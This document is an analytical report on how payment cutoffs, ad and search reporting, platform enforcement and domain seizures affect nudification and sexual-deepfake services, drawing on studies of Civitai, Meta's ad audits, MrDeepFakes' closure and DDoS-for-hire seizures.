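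Test purchases like those of Levchenko and colleagues could settle how many companies collect the money, since the card records would show this. Buying a $10 bundle from each site on ISD's list would cost less than $2,000. Nobody appears to have run this test on nudification services.

If a customer already owns cryptocurrency and sends it straight to the operator, no payment processor is involved. A complainant can still write to the exchange where the operator converts it into ordinary money, but first has to find out which exchange that is. If the operator's wallet address is published, an evaluator can often compare the payments to it before and after a takedown, because many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of transactions.

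### Civitai without card payments

The closest recent test involved Civitai, a general-purpose website where people share AI models and buy a site currency called Buzz to generate images. It is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using it to make sexual images without consent.

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose its ability to take payments, according to a post by the company (Civitai, 2025). Civitai offered narrower restrictions instead. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes a ban on several kinds of fetish content and new limits on content showing real people. Creators could no longer earn money from content showing real people, and users would find it harder to discover.

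The processor still left, a day before the date Civitai had given customers in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). That week Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes Civitai as saying the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". New laws in the United States and Europe also contributed to the ban.

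Civitai kept its other sexual content and tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The new rules may also have contributed to the drop by driving customers away. Civitai had urged people to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships before the cut-off, so some had no need to buy again.

Civitai had expected card payments to return within about a month, but they did not return until October, nearly five months after the cut-off. They came back through Stripe on a separate site limited to non-sexual content. The main site still allowed sexual images, but customers could no longer make them with the free Buzz they earned through activity there. Civitai also announced plans for software that would let anyone run a similar community, so that no payment company could shut down every such community.

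In November 2026 Civitai was still running two sites. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's updates, shows that the site at the original address now checks model descriptions for mature content. The other site labels models whose licences prohibit such content.

Losing card payments hurt Civitai, which wanted to stay in business openly, and getting them back took far longer than moving a website. The pressure also led Civitai to ban models of real people, the change that mattered most to victims. Civitai could give up those models and keep most of its business, but a nudification service cannot, because images of real people are what it sells. An operator who already disguises the business may also find another way to take cards more quickly than Civitai did.

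The ban also failed to remove the models from circulation. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. But payment pressure also led at least one of Civitai's competitors, Tensor.Art, to temporarily restrict pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

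### The attorneys general's letter

In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them. They complained that some sellers displayed the companies' logos. They asked that each company drop such sellers once it was "on notice" and also be "actively working to identify and remove" others (quoted by Ding and colleagues).

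None of the six companies appears to have published a reply. ISD still found PayPal's name on 20 sites and Visa's on 19 in March 2026, but this doesn't show whether the companies ignored the letter, because the sites could have kept displaying the names after the companies closed every account.

The letter goes further than the spam complaints did by asking the payment companies to search for these sellers themselves. Like hosts, the companies can use their account records to link sites that share an owner. They could also publish how many accounts they closed and how long each closure took, which would answer the attorneys general better than a statement of policy.

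Evidence about a named service can start the 30-day period under California's AB 621, whereas a letter about the trade as a whole gives a payment company little information about any one customer. If an attorney general or city attorney repeated the 2025 request with a list of sites and checkout addresses, the companies would be under much more pressure.

### Lawful sexual content

Payment companies often refuse sexual content whether or not the people shown agreed to it. Stripe's list of businesses it won't serve, quoted by 404 Media, includes pornography and adult services. Such a rule makes a notice easier to write, since a site's own nude samples may be enough to prove a breach. The rule also excludes adults who sell sexual material lawfully.

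Stripe stopped serving WishTender, a lawful gift platform popular with dominatrixes, in early 2024. 404 Media reported that users in the United States would be unable to receive gifts through their Stripe accounts after 15 February. At the time, Stripe was still processing payments for Civitai and for another site where people made AI pornography, even though people were using one of these sites to make images without consent.

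The same problem affected video games in 2025. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticises the pressure on Itch.io, an online store for independent games, and contrasts it with the pressure on Civitai, where people had used some of its models to harm others.

This objection is serious because a few companies control card payments, which is also why payment complaints are effective. A lawful business that loses its host can rent another, but one that loses access to cards may find no replacement. McCoy and colleagues' account of the penalties suggests why a cautious bank would drop a doubtful customer, since keeping one risks fines and closing an innocent account costs the bank little.

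Supporters of payment pressure can reply that years of reporting on the harm had not been enough, and that Civitai acted on models of real people only when its income was at risk. That is a good argument for using payment pressure against nonconsensual images, but it doesn't justify the processors' demand that Civitai remove all sexual content.

A notice can avoid the wider problem by basing the complaint on consent. The processor could then ask the operator how it confirms that the person in each photograph agreed, and suspend the account if it gets no satisfactory answer. An adult performer selling her own pictures can answer with an identity document, but the operator of a nudification site that never checks for consent could not answer.

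## Reporting advertisements, promotional accounts and messaging bots

A service that can take payments still needs customers to find it. The effect of reporting it to a search engine, social network, advertising platform or messaging service depends on how many customers find it there and how easily someone can restore its presence.

### Where visitors come from

ISD used SimilarWeb's estimates to divide 161 million visits to the ten largest sites, from December 2025 to February 2026, by source.

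| Source of visit | Visits | Share | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by typing the address or opening a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Registrar or host |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engine |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | The linking site or its host |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social network |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising platform |
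| Email and paid search | About 12,000 | Under 0.01% | Email provider or search engine |

A complete advertising ban would have removed about 4.4 million of these visits, or 2.7 percent. It is unclear whether SimilarWeb counts a click on a Facebook advertisement as display advertising or as social media. Even if every visit from Facebook and Instagram came from an uncounted advertisement, the ban would have removed only 5.2 million visits, or 3.3 percent.

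The effect of an advertising ban on new customers could be larger, because most people who type an address already know the site. Excluding direct visits, advertising supplied 5.7 percent of the remaining 76.5 million. Some search visits also come from returning customers who typed the service's name. If these made up half of search visits, advertising's share of the remaining visits would be about 8 percent. If customers gained through advertising return as often as everyone else, a ban would eventually reduce total visits by a similar proportion, unless those customers found the site another way.

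Advertising matters much more to small services than to large ones. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found that the advertisers were mostly sites and apps with tens of thousands of monthly visits or downloads, while the largest services relied on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers. CrushAI, which has since closed, is the extreme case. The technology news site DIGIT cites research by 404 Media that traced about 90 percent of CrushAI's traffic to Meta's platforms, mainly through advertisements. A ban on these advertisements would probably have the most effect on the growth of new services, but it might also hamper an established service that has to tell customers about a new address after losing its old one.

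Removing advertisements would do less to stop people who already know where to find these services. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) describes a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half of whom said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said that many teenagers already knew how to reach these services directly or through messaging apps.

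### Search results

Search engines sent the ten sites about nine times as many visits as display advertising did. In ISD's 2026 searches, Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to nudification tools on the first page of results. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that in ISD's 2025 study, Bing's top result was a nudification tool for all three search terms tested.

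Many of the top search results in 2026 were articles ranking the "best" tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A notice to a search engine should list these articles as well as the services, since removing a service's own pages leaves the articles that link to it. The search engine would also have to drop the service's whole domain to stop people finding it by name. ISD doesn't separate searches for a service's name from general searches, so it is unclear how many of the 40.3 million visits a narrower removal would prevent.

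Some sites that carry this promotion would want to delete it. Between August and October 2025, Graphika found that Google search results included promotional PDFs for nudification and AI companion services that someone had placed on dozens of university and government websites. Asking a university's web team to remove a file should work more easily than asking a site that earns money from its rankings, because the university gains nothing from the file.

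AI chatbots could become another way of finding these services. ISD asked six of them for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused, including Grok. But Graphika found Grok naming and linking to such services on X when users asked which app had made a particular picture. The questions and settings differed, so a chatbot's refusal to list these apps is weak evidence that it won't recommend one in conversation.

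### Meta's lawsuit

Meta forbids advertisements for nudification services on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company it said was behind CrushAI. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) says the company kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. The complaint put the total at more than 87,000 by February 2025. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Meta accused the company of using at least 170 business accounts to buy them.

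Meta asked the court to bar Joy Timeline from advertising such apps on its platforms and to award $289,200 in damages, according to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025). The damages sought come to about $3.30 per advertisement, but they exceed the roughly $45,600 in subscription payments that Bellingcat could infer from a trademark application. Those records covered only one app up to August 2024.

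By the time Bellingcat published its findings, a week after Meta sued, the CrushAI sites it had found were offline or showed a maintenance notice. The lawsuit probably didn't close them, since a representative said the team had decided to shut down months earlier, and the service's account on X had disappeared in May. Losing the advertisements that supplied most of its visitors may have mattered more, although the representative gave no reason for the shutdown.

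Bellingcat also linked two other companies to the service, and one of them had the same two shareholders as Joy Timeline. An injunction against one company might leave its owners free to advertise through another, so a complaint to Meta should include any corporate records that connect the companies.

### Advertisements after the lawsuit

Meta announced new detection technology on the day it sued. It also said it had broken up four networks of advertising accounts that year and shared more than 3,800 web addresses with other companies through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging safety information. Outside researchers have continued to find the advertisements. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* describes an operator who had already run 330 more ads through other pages and accounts while Meta was blocking the ads for one of the operator's sites.

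The main audits published in 2026 overlap, so their totals shouldn't be added together.

| Audit | Advertisements found | What Meta had done |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, early 2026 | 4,431 since 4 December 2025 | Unclear from the published total |
| Tech Transparency Project, July | More than 7,600, from 43 pages, for apps that it confirmed could undress women | Removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 related pages it studied; at least two dozen pages kept advertising |
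| Indicator, September | 11,336 since February | Removed 85.7%; took no action on 1,616 |
| AI Forensics, November | More than 84,000 since 1 January, matched to one network of apps | Counted just over 3,000 linked to the network's domains, most already removed |

The September figure comes from Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*. The 85.7 percent removal rate includes removals at any time, and an advertisement may have brought in its customers within days. In the July audit, *Broken Promises*, Tech Transparency Project couldn't tell whether Meta had removed advertisements during or after their scheduled run. Meta took days to remove even advertisements containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

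The rate also leaves out advertisements that Meta rejected before anyone saw them. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* gives Meta's count of more than 340,000 advertisements removed between November and January, far more than any outside audit found. Without knowing how many advertisements were submitted and how many people saw the ones that ran, outsiders can't tell whether enforcement is improving.

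Mantzarlis found that at least 5,909 of the advertisements, or 52 percent, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking new advertisements against that list could have stopped more than half of the sample before it ran. Meta replied that criminals were changing their tactics to avoid moderation. That explanation is plausible for advertisements from unknown domains but weak for those that matched a list Meta already had.

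Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, argues that Meta tolerates these advertisements because it earns money from resellers in China. Chinese businesses buy nearly all their advertising on Meta through 11 authorised agencies, and all 210 pages in the July audit named one of them, GatherOne, as advertiser and payer. The project cites a Reuters report, based on internal Meta documents, that Meta doesn't act immediately when its automated systems flag advertisements from these agencies' accounts. This delay would benefit nudification services even if Meta doesn't intend to protect them.

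Complainants can also usefully send notices to advertising agencies. After the July report, GatherOne said it had suspended new account applications for nudification, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. That may do more than removing one page, although the advertisers could try another agency. Advertisements shown in the European Union must disclose who paid for them, so a complainant can look up the payer in Meta's public advertising library and write to Meta and the agency at the same time.

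### What to put in a notice about an advertisement

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Graphika identified four networks of Facebook pages advertising nudification services. In one network, 20 pages advertised ten domains that led to identical websites. The pages in another shared a phone number or a stock photograph but advertised four different services, which suggests that someone was selling promotion to several operators. Reporting a single page in such a network would leave the others running.

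The advertisements rarely mentioned undressing, and some of the websites showed automated checkers a harmless page. A notice should therefore include the advertisement's entry in Meta's Ad Library, the address a person reaches after clicking, and any details the pages have in common.

Reporting lists of domains has produced the largest responses. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a letter to Meta about the network of disguised apps that AI Forensics traced. After WIRED gave Meta more than 400 associated domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. In 2025, Meta had banned a Hong Kong company apparently linked to the network, but the company kept trying to advertise. The senators asked Meta why it counted so few of the 84,000 advertisements, and gave it until 9 December 2026 to answer. Meta's count may be lower partly because it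 counted by domain, while the researchers matched advertisements to the network more broadly.

### Automated accounts on X

Graphika also tracked a network of about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that promoted one large nudification service. They posted more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and the end of February 2026, using 16 versions of much the same text. Indicator publicly described the network in June 2025, and ISD did in October. It was still posting about eight months after the first report and four after the second.

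On a survival curve, the network would be a censored observation at about eight months. However, a published report isn't a notice with a recorded delivery time, and Graphika doesn't say how many accounts X suspended. The accounts averaged fewer than two posts each, as would be expected if X were deleting them quickly and the operator were replacing them, but this could also mean that the operator used each account only once or twice.

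X could have disrupted the whole network by blocking the service's address, which the posts linked to, without having to find every account. This would have made all 74,000 posts much less useful to the operator. ISD found that people could still open all ten of the largest nudification sites from X, which suggests that X was not blocking the addresses of even the best-known services.

The network is probably less important than its number of accounts suggests, since the posts Graphika examined got little or no engagement. In ISD's wider sample of promotional posts, those with video averaged 891 engagements, compared with 21 for text alone, and one post passed 33,500. Two services accounted for 82 percent of the 5,745 direct links ISD found on X. Someone with limited time should ask X to block links to those two services and report the popular videos before working through thousands of ignored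 accounts.

YouTube accounted for 1.82 million visits to the ten largest sites and X for 1.3 million, although ISD's monitoring collected almost ten times as many relevant posts from X. The number of posts therefore does not show which social network sends the most customers. YouTube videos promoted particular services and advertised discount codes. YouTube forbids links to sexually explicit sites, so someone reporting a video can cite that rule without proving that the service undresses people without their consent.

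### Affiliate payments

Many promoters don't work for the services they advertise. In an affiliate programme, a service gives each promoter a personal link and pays them a share of what customers spend after using it. ISD found dedicated pages for such programmes on at least 12 of its 181 sites, and references to them on several more. Some services also give credits to ordinary users who promote them. TikTok posters said they received free credits for each promotional video.

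This makes promoters easy to replace. At a 40 percent commission, the highest rate ISD saw, a promoter earns about $4 from one sale of a $9.99 bundle, which is enough reason to open another free social media account after losing one. The operator loses little when a platform suspends a promoter, because it pays only for sales and anyone else who sees the offer can join.

Notices work better against the infrastructure that all promoters share. If a social network blocks the service's domain, every affiliate link stops working there, although promoters may get around the block with a redirecting address. A complainant can also report the affiliate programme to the company that supplies its software. One large service tracked its affiliates with a commercial product sold to ordinary online shops. If that supplier closed the account, the operator would have to move its promoters to another system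 and give them new links, and some might leave if they lost commissions they were owed.

Promoters may face more legal risk than hosts or registrars, since someone who earns a commission advertising an undressing service can hardly claim not to know what it does. California's AB 621 seems well suited to cases against promoters, though a complainant would first have to identify the promoter.

### Telegram bots

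A Telegram bot is an account run by software. Customers of a nudification bot send it a photograph in a chat and receive the altered image there, without visiting a website. ISD counted at least 36 of these bots and found two channels sharing the results, each with around 74,000 members. Only about 248,000 visits to the ten largest sites came from Telegram, but that figure excludes use of the bots themselves.

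Telegram's terms prohibit illegal pornographic material in public channels and bots. A notice should name the bot, include the description that advertises undressing, and mention any payments in Telegram's own currency. Removing the bot ends access through that account, but the operator still has the image model, the server and any website connected to the bot.

ISD cites a 2024 WIRED investigation that found Telegram seemed to remove such bots only after journalists reported them, and that new ones quickly replaced them. Nobody appears to have published how many days these bots stay offline or what share come back. ISD's count of 36 was taken at one point in time, so it can't distinguish new operators from returning ones.

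Bot descriptions often tell customers what to do if the bot is removed, and sometimes link to a backup. If the backup is already running, the service remains available even if Telegram deletes the first bot within minutes. A notice should therefore list the backup bots and linked channels so that Telegram can remove them together. Articles ranking the "best" bots should also be reported to search engines, because their authors often update them as Telegram removes bots.

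## Whether services and their users come back

In 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum where users shared face-swapped pornography, mostly of famous women. MrDeepFakes, a website for the same material, opened a week later, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Ding and Suresh (2025) report in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that the creators of DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program, built the new site to encourage people to use their code. Reddit's ban did not affect the software or the people who wrote it.

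MrDeepFakes became the largest site of its kind. Ding and Suresh put its total views at more than a billion by 2023, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors. Similar material also returned to Reddit. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) searched six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content between June and November 2025 and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app. Two-thirds of these included a referral link.

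MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service and that the site had lost data. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be MrDeepFakes would be fake. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reports that the forums and videos were also gone.

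The operators' message didn't name the provider, so outsiders can't tell whether the provider was responding to a notice. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, on 28 April, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat a link between the two events as unconfirmed.

Ten months later, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale found 38 other sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes in operation. Ding and Suresh cite an earlier count of more than 50, but the two counts come from different searches, so they aren't evidence of a decline. Some of the 38 sites may also be older than MrDeepFakes' closure, so we can't conclude that new sites replaced it. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports that Cloudflare, Google and Proton were among the sites' dominant suppliers. The sites evidently hadn't needed to use obscure providers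 that ignore complaints.

### How the forum study worked

Counting sites doesn't show what happened to the people who used MrDeepFakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to find out by measuring activity on three other websites that host the same kind of material. They gave two of them code names to avoid advertising them:

- Website A is a forum for sexual images with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes and deepfakes.
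- Website B is an image-sharing site where users choose the tags for their own posts, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- The third is 4chan's Adult Requests board, which Cui and colleagues later studied. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and classed 86 percent as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people.

The researchers counted posts for 48 weeks, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. For Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after not having done so in the previous two months. The last 23 weeks came after the House vote.

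Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the House vote and the closure as a single event and estimated what would have happened without it, using a method called synthetic control:

1. Choose the section of the site that the event should affect, here the one for deepfakes, and a pool of sections that it shouldn't, here other kinds of pornography.
2. Find the mix of sections from the pool that best matches the deepfake section's weekly posts before the event. The mix might be 30 percent of one section and 70 percent of another, and the shares must add up to 100 percent.
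3. Calculate the same mix for each week after the event. The result is the estimate of what the deepfake section would have done anyway.
4. Subtract the estimate from the actual number of posts. The difference is the gap.

Suppose the mix closely tracked a section with about 1,000 posts a week before the event. If the mix had 1,100 posts a week after the event and the section had 1,500, the gap would be 400 posts a week.

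The estimate never fits perfectly, so there is always some gap. To judge whether it grew, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro squared the weekly gaps, averaged them separately before and after the event, and divided the second average by the first. A ratio of 100 means the typical gap became ten times as large, since 10² = 100.

Placebo tests then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had affected that one. If many of these sections had equally high ratios, the deepfake section's result could easily be due to chance. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections tested, so ranking first among 27 gives 1/27, or 0.037.

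### What happened to posting

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 79 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 26 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 68 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 15 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
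| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 6 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 27 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 43 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Posting rose above the estimate on all three sites. Over 23 weeks, the extra posts came to about 23 percent of everything posted in Website A's deepfake section during the study. The figure was 15 percent for the 4chan board and 5 percent for Website B's "AI-generated" tag. The changes for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were no larger than expected from the placebo tests.

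Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The evidence for the increase is convincing, because a first-place rank on three separate sites is unlikely to be luck. The evidence that the law or the closure caused it is much weaker.

### What else could explain the increase

The House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes were a week apart, and the study counts posts by the week, so it can't separate their effects. Civitai's ban on models of real people also took effect that May and could have changed where people went for images.

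On Website A, posting began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law, though it is hard to see why that would make them post more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation using 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, as the event date. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio rose from 79 to 635 because the "before" period no longer included the weeks when posting was already above the estimate. That supports a start in March, when MrDeepFakes was still open.

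An outage may have distorted the 4chan estimate. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. The request board and its estimate both took until about 19 May to return to their earlier trend. If people who wanted synthetic images returned faster than users of the other adult boards, the difference would appear as an effect of the law. The p-value is also weak support. Only ten boards were suitable for the placebo test, so the value could not have fallen below 0.10, however large the increase.

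A more general explanation is that AI tools were improving. Better image and video models would bring more posts to a deepfake section but not to sections for ordinary pornography, so the gap between them would widen even if nothing had happened to MrDeepFakes. The method can't correct for a trend that affects only the section under study.

MrDeepFakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week over seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts, so MrDeepFakes contributors who moved there can account for only part of the rise unless they began posting far more often. MrDeepFakes had many more viewers than contributors, and some of those viewers may have started posting or requesting images after they lost the site. The study doesn't track individuals across sites, so it can't identify any who did.

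The law may also have affected the comparison sections. The Take It Down Act covers real intimate images as well as synthetic ones, and Website A's comparison sections include some for material from paid platforms and social media accounts. If the law discouraged posting there, the estimate would fall and the deepfake section would seem to have grown. On Website B, users may have changed the tags they chose.

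Post counts are also a poor measure of harm. The 4chan count includes requests and comments, while a single post on Website B can contain thousands of pictures. The counts also don't show how many different women are depicted. The study leaves out the views that MrDeepFakes lost when it closed. A woman whose videos disappeared with the site may have been better off even if posting increased elsewhere.

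These findings don't test how well notices work, because the platforms' 48-hour duty began in May 2026, eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the three sites was removing this material during the study. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and 4chan's posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request. The study measures how users responded to the loss of one large site and to a new law that nobody was yet enforcing against these sites. Those two events didn't produce a large fall in posting on the other three.

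4chan closed its Adult Requests board in May 2026, the month the duty began. *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, by Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, reports that discussion of AI image-making then grew on the site's Technology board. Its search found more than 36,000 posts there between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day, and many were about harmless uses of AI. The closed board had received well over 1,000 posts a day during the earlier study, so only a small part of its activity visibly moved. The other users may have stopped, or gone to private groups that researchers can't see. The count also starts after the closure, so it can't be compared with earlier activity on the Technology board.

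### Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services are much better documented than those of nudification services. DDoS-for-hire services let customers pay to knock a website or home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Like nudification services, they are cheap websites that need no technical skill, attract many teenagers and often use Cloudflare and Namecheap. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after police in several countries seized the services' domains in two waves. The researchers had checked every working service weekly before the seizures, so they knew what each one was doing when it lost its domain.

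| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Services that used them | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean time from seizure to return | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fall, which lasted about six weeks | No clear effect |

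Most services that returned after the first wave kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of their web address. Some operators already had spare domains. Others bought one after the seizure, announced it on Telegram and gave subscribers extra days to make up for the interruption.

All 11 services in the second wave came back, but nine of them had already returned once, so the police were mostly targeting operators who had shown that they would not give up. The result is weak evidence of how a first seizure would affect an ordinary operator. In the first wave, almost half of the services disappeared for good.

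Seizures also drove many customers away from the services that returned. Before the first wave, the seized domains together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacement domains settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80 to 90 percent, but that figure compares traffic to the services that returned with traffic to all those that had lost a domain. If the returning services had received only half of the original visits, they would have kept 40 to 50 percent of their traffic. Even so, a service can be back online within a day and still lose much of its business, a loss that measures of availability alone would not show.

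A nudification service might recover its visitors more easily because affiliates who earn commission have a reason to spread its new address. But about half of the visits to the largest sites are direct, so many customers would still have to learn that the address had changed.

Attacks recovered even though the seized services had lost customers. Two large services that together claimed more than half of all attacks had survived both waves, but Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to new, small services. Part of the original fall may also have been seasonal, because attacks often drop around Christmas.

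The police also redirected the seized domains to a warning page and recorded who visited. About a quarter of the visitors, counted by IP address, went to more than one seized domain. These people already knew of several services and could switch without searching. The other three quarters visited only one, so they may have been easier to deter, though some probably knew of services that the police hadn't seized.

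Seizing a supplier can affect businesses that the police never identified. Some DDoS services sold their capacity to smaller ones through automated connections, much as a few nudification sites sell access to their image models. Within a week of the first wave of seizures, these connections to the seized domains had fallen by about 80 percent. Ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of the connections. The figures don't show how many of the smaller services closed and how many found another supplier.

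### Why returning is cheap

A nudification operator who loses a domain or a host usually still has the software and the image model, so returning mostly means reconnecting payments and telling customers where to go. Operators who run several domains may not need to set up a new site.

New operators can start almost as easily. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 nudification programs built on open face-swapping models such as DeepFaceLab. They warn that when someone takes down a code repository, new ones can appear just as quickly. They don't measure this, but their search for "deepfake" on GitHub, the code-sharing site, returned 7,200 repositories, so removing any one would make little difference to someone looking for the software.

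People also teach each other to make these images without a commercial service. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion between June and November 2025 and used software to label who was sharing images, requesting them or teaching others. About 1.3 percent of the posts came from people they call educators, who answered questions and shared guides.

The researchers could follow individually the 391 users in the discussion who posted under a name, but these users wrote only about 4 percent of the posts. Seventy-one of them began posting synthetic images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of the 71 had previously exchanged messages with an educator. This fits the idea that teaching creates new producers but doesn't prove it, because the people keenest to make images would also be the most likely to ask for help. Medeiros and colleagues don't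 report how many users talked to an educator and never posted an image, which is the number needed for a comparison.

The teaching may matter more because requests often go unanswered. The software detected an image in reply to only 62 of 17,702 requests. It probably missed some replies, but a person whose request goes unanswered has a reason to learn the method or pay for a nudification service. Closing a commercial service could lead some of its customers to make images on their own computers instead.

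It is easier to remove guides than the knowledge they contain. By the time Medeiros and colleagues submitted their paper, many of the guides they had examined were no longer accessible. Production also depends on a small group. Cui and colleagues found that the most prolific person on the Adult Requests board made 780 images and videos in 41 days, about 3 percent of the total. Action against a few such people could noticeably affect a forum, at least until others replaced them.

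### Models of real people

A general image model may draw a celebrity's face badly. To fix this, users train a small additional file on photographs of one person and load it alongside the main model. Civitai banned these "models of real people" in May 2025, and users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face.

Cui and colleagues traced where such files go after removal. They collected 4,216 working links to models that people on 4chan had shared. Of these links, 1,451 led to models that their publishers described as sexual. More than half of those reproduced a particular person, and together they depicted 492 people, almost all famous women.

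Of the sexual models, 98.7 percent came through a single website that keeps copies of models deleted elsewhere. Almost every model on that website had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original sites had deleted 63 percent of them at least once, but the files were still available through other links.

The 63 percent figure shows that deletion from the original site often fails to stop distribution. It isn't the share of deleted models that survive, because Cui and colleagues collected only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had disappeared completely. A better test would start with a list of models that Civitai had deleted and check how many were still available a month and a year later.

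Cui and colleagues conclude that model-sharing sites should concentrate on stopping these files before publication. That is sensible, since a file nobody has downloaded can't return. But one archive supplied almost everything in their sample, so a notice to its host could reach far more files than separate notices about each model. The archive's users could upload their copies elsewhere, although they would first have to agree on a new place and rebuild the catalogue.

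Civitai's ban seems to have caused some difficulty for people making these images. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who complained in July 2025 about being unable to find models for two celebrities and said people now had to make new ones privately. Mentions of models and other tools on the forum rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the ban moved sharing to 4chan, but their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no earlier level to compare with.

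Deleting these models protects celebrities more than private individuals. Cui and colleagues point out that people can now make a nude image or a short sexual video from one ordinary photograph, without training a model of the person. Deleting a model of an actress therefore does not protect a student whose classmate has one picture of her.

### Services that stayed closed

The operators of MrDeepFakes have apparently kept their promise not to relaunch it, and Medeiros and colleagues still described the site as defunct in November 2026. It was an archive of videos with a forum attached, and the operators said they had lost its data, which is harder to replace than a domain. Someone could open a similar site, but they would have to collect the videos and attract contributors again.

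Publicity may also have mattered. In 2025 Bellingcat and CBC News reported that a Canadian pharmacist was a key figure behind MrDeepFakes. An anonymous operator can start again under another name much more easily than one whom journalists have identified. But this is only one case, and nobody has established whether the lost data, the lost provider or the fear of exposure was decisive.

A nudification service makes each picture to order, so it has no comparable archive to lose, and an operator who saved the software can offer the same product the next day. A closure like that of MrDeepFakes is therefore more likely to last for a gallery than for a generator, unless it also cuts off the generator's payments or makes its operator unwilling to continue.

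The 23 DDoS services that never returned provide some evidence about operators' willingness to continue. Two operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. The day after the first seizures, a message on one operator's Telegram channel described the income as risky and unsustainable. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people at about the same time. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly remove the less committed operators. Their data don't show how many left because of the arrests and how many because they had lost a domain, but the two together may deter people whom neither would deter alone.

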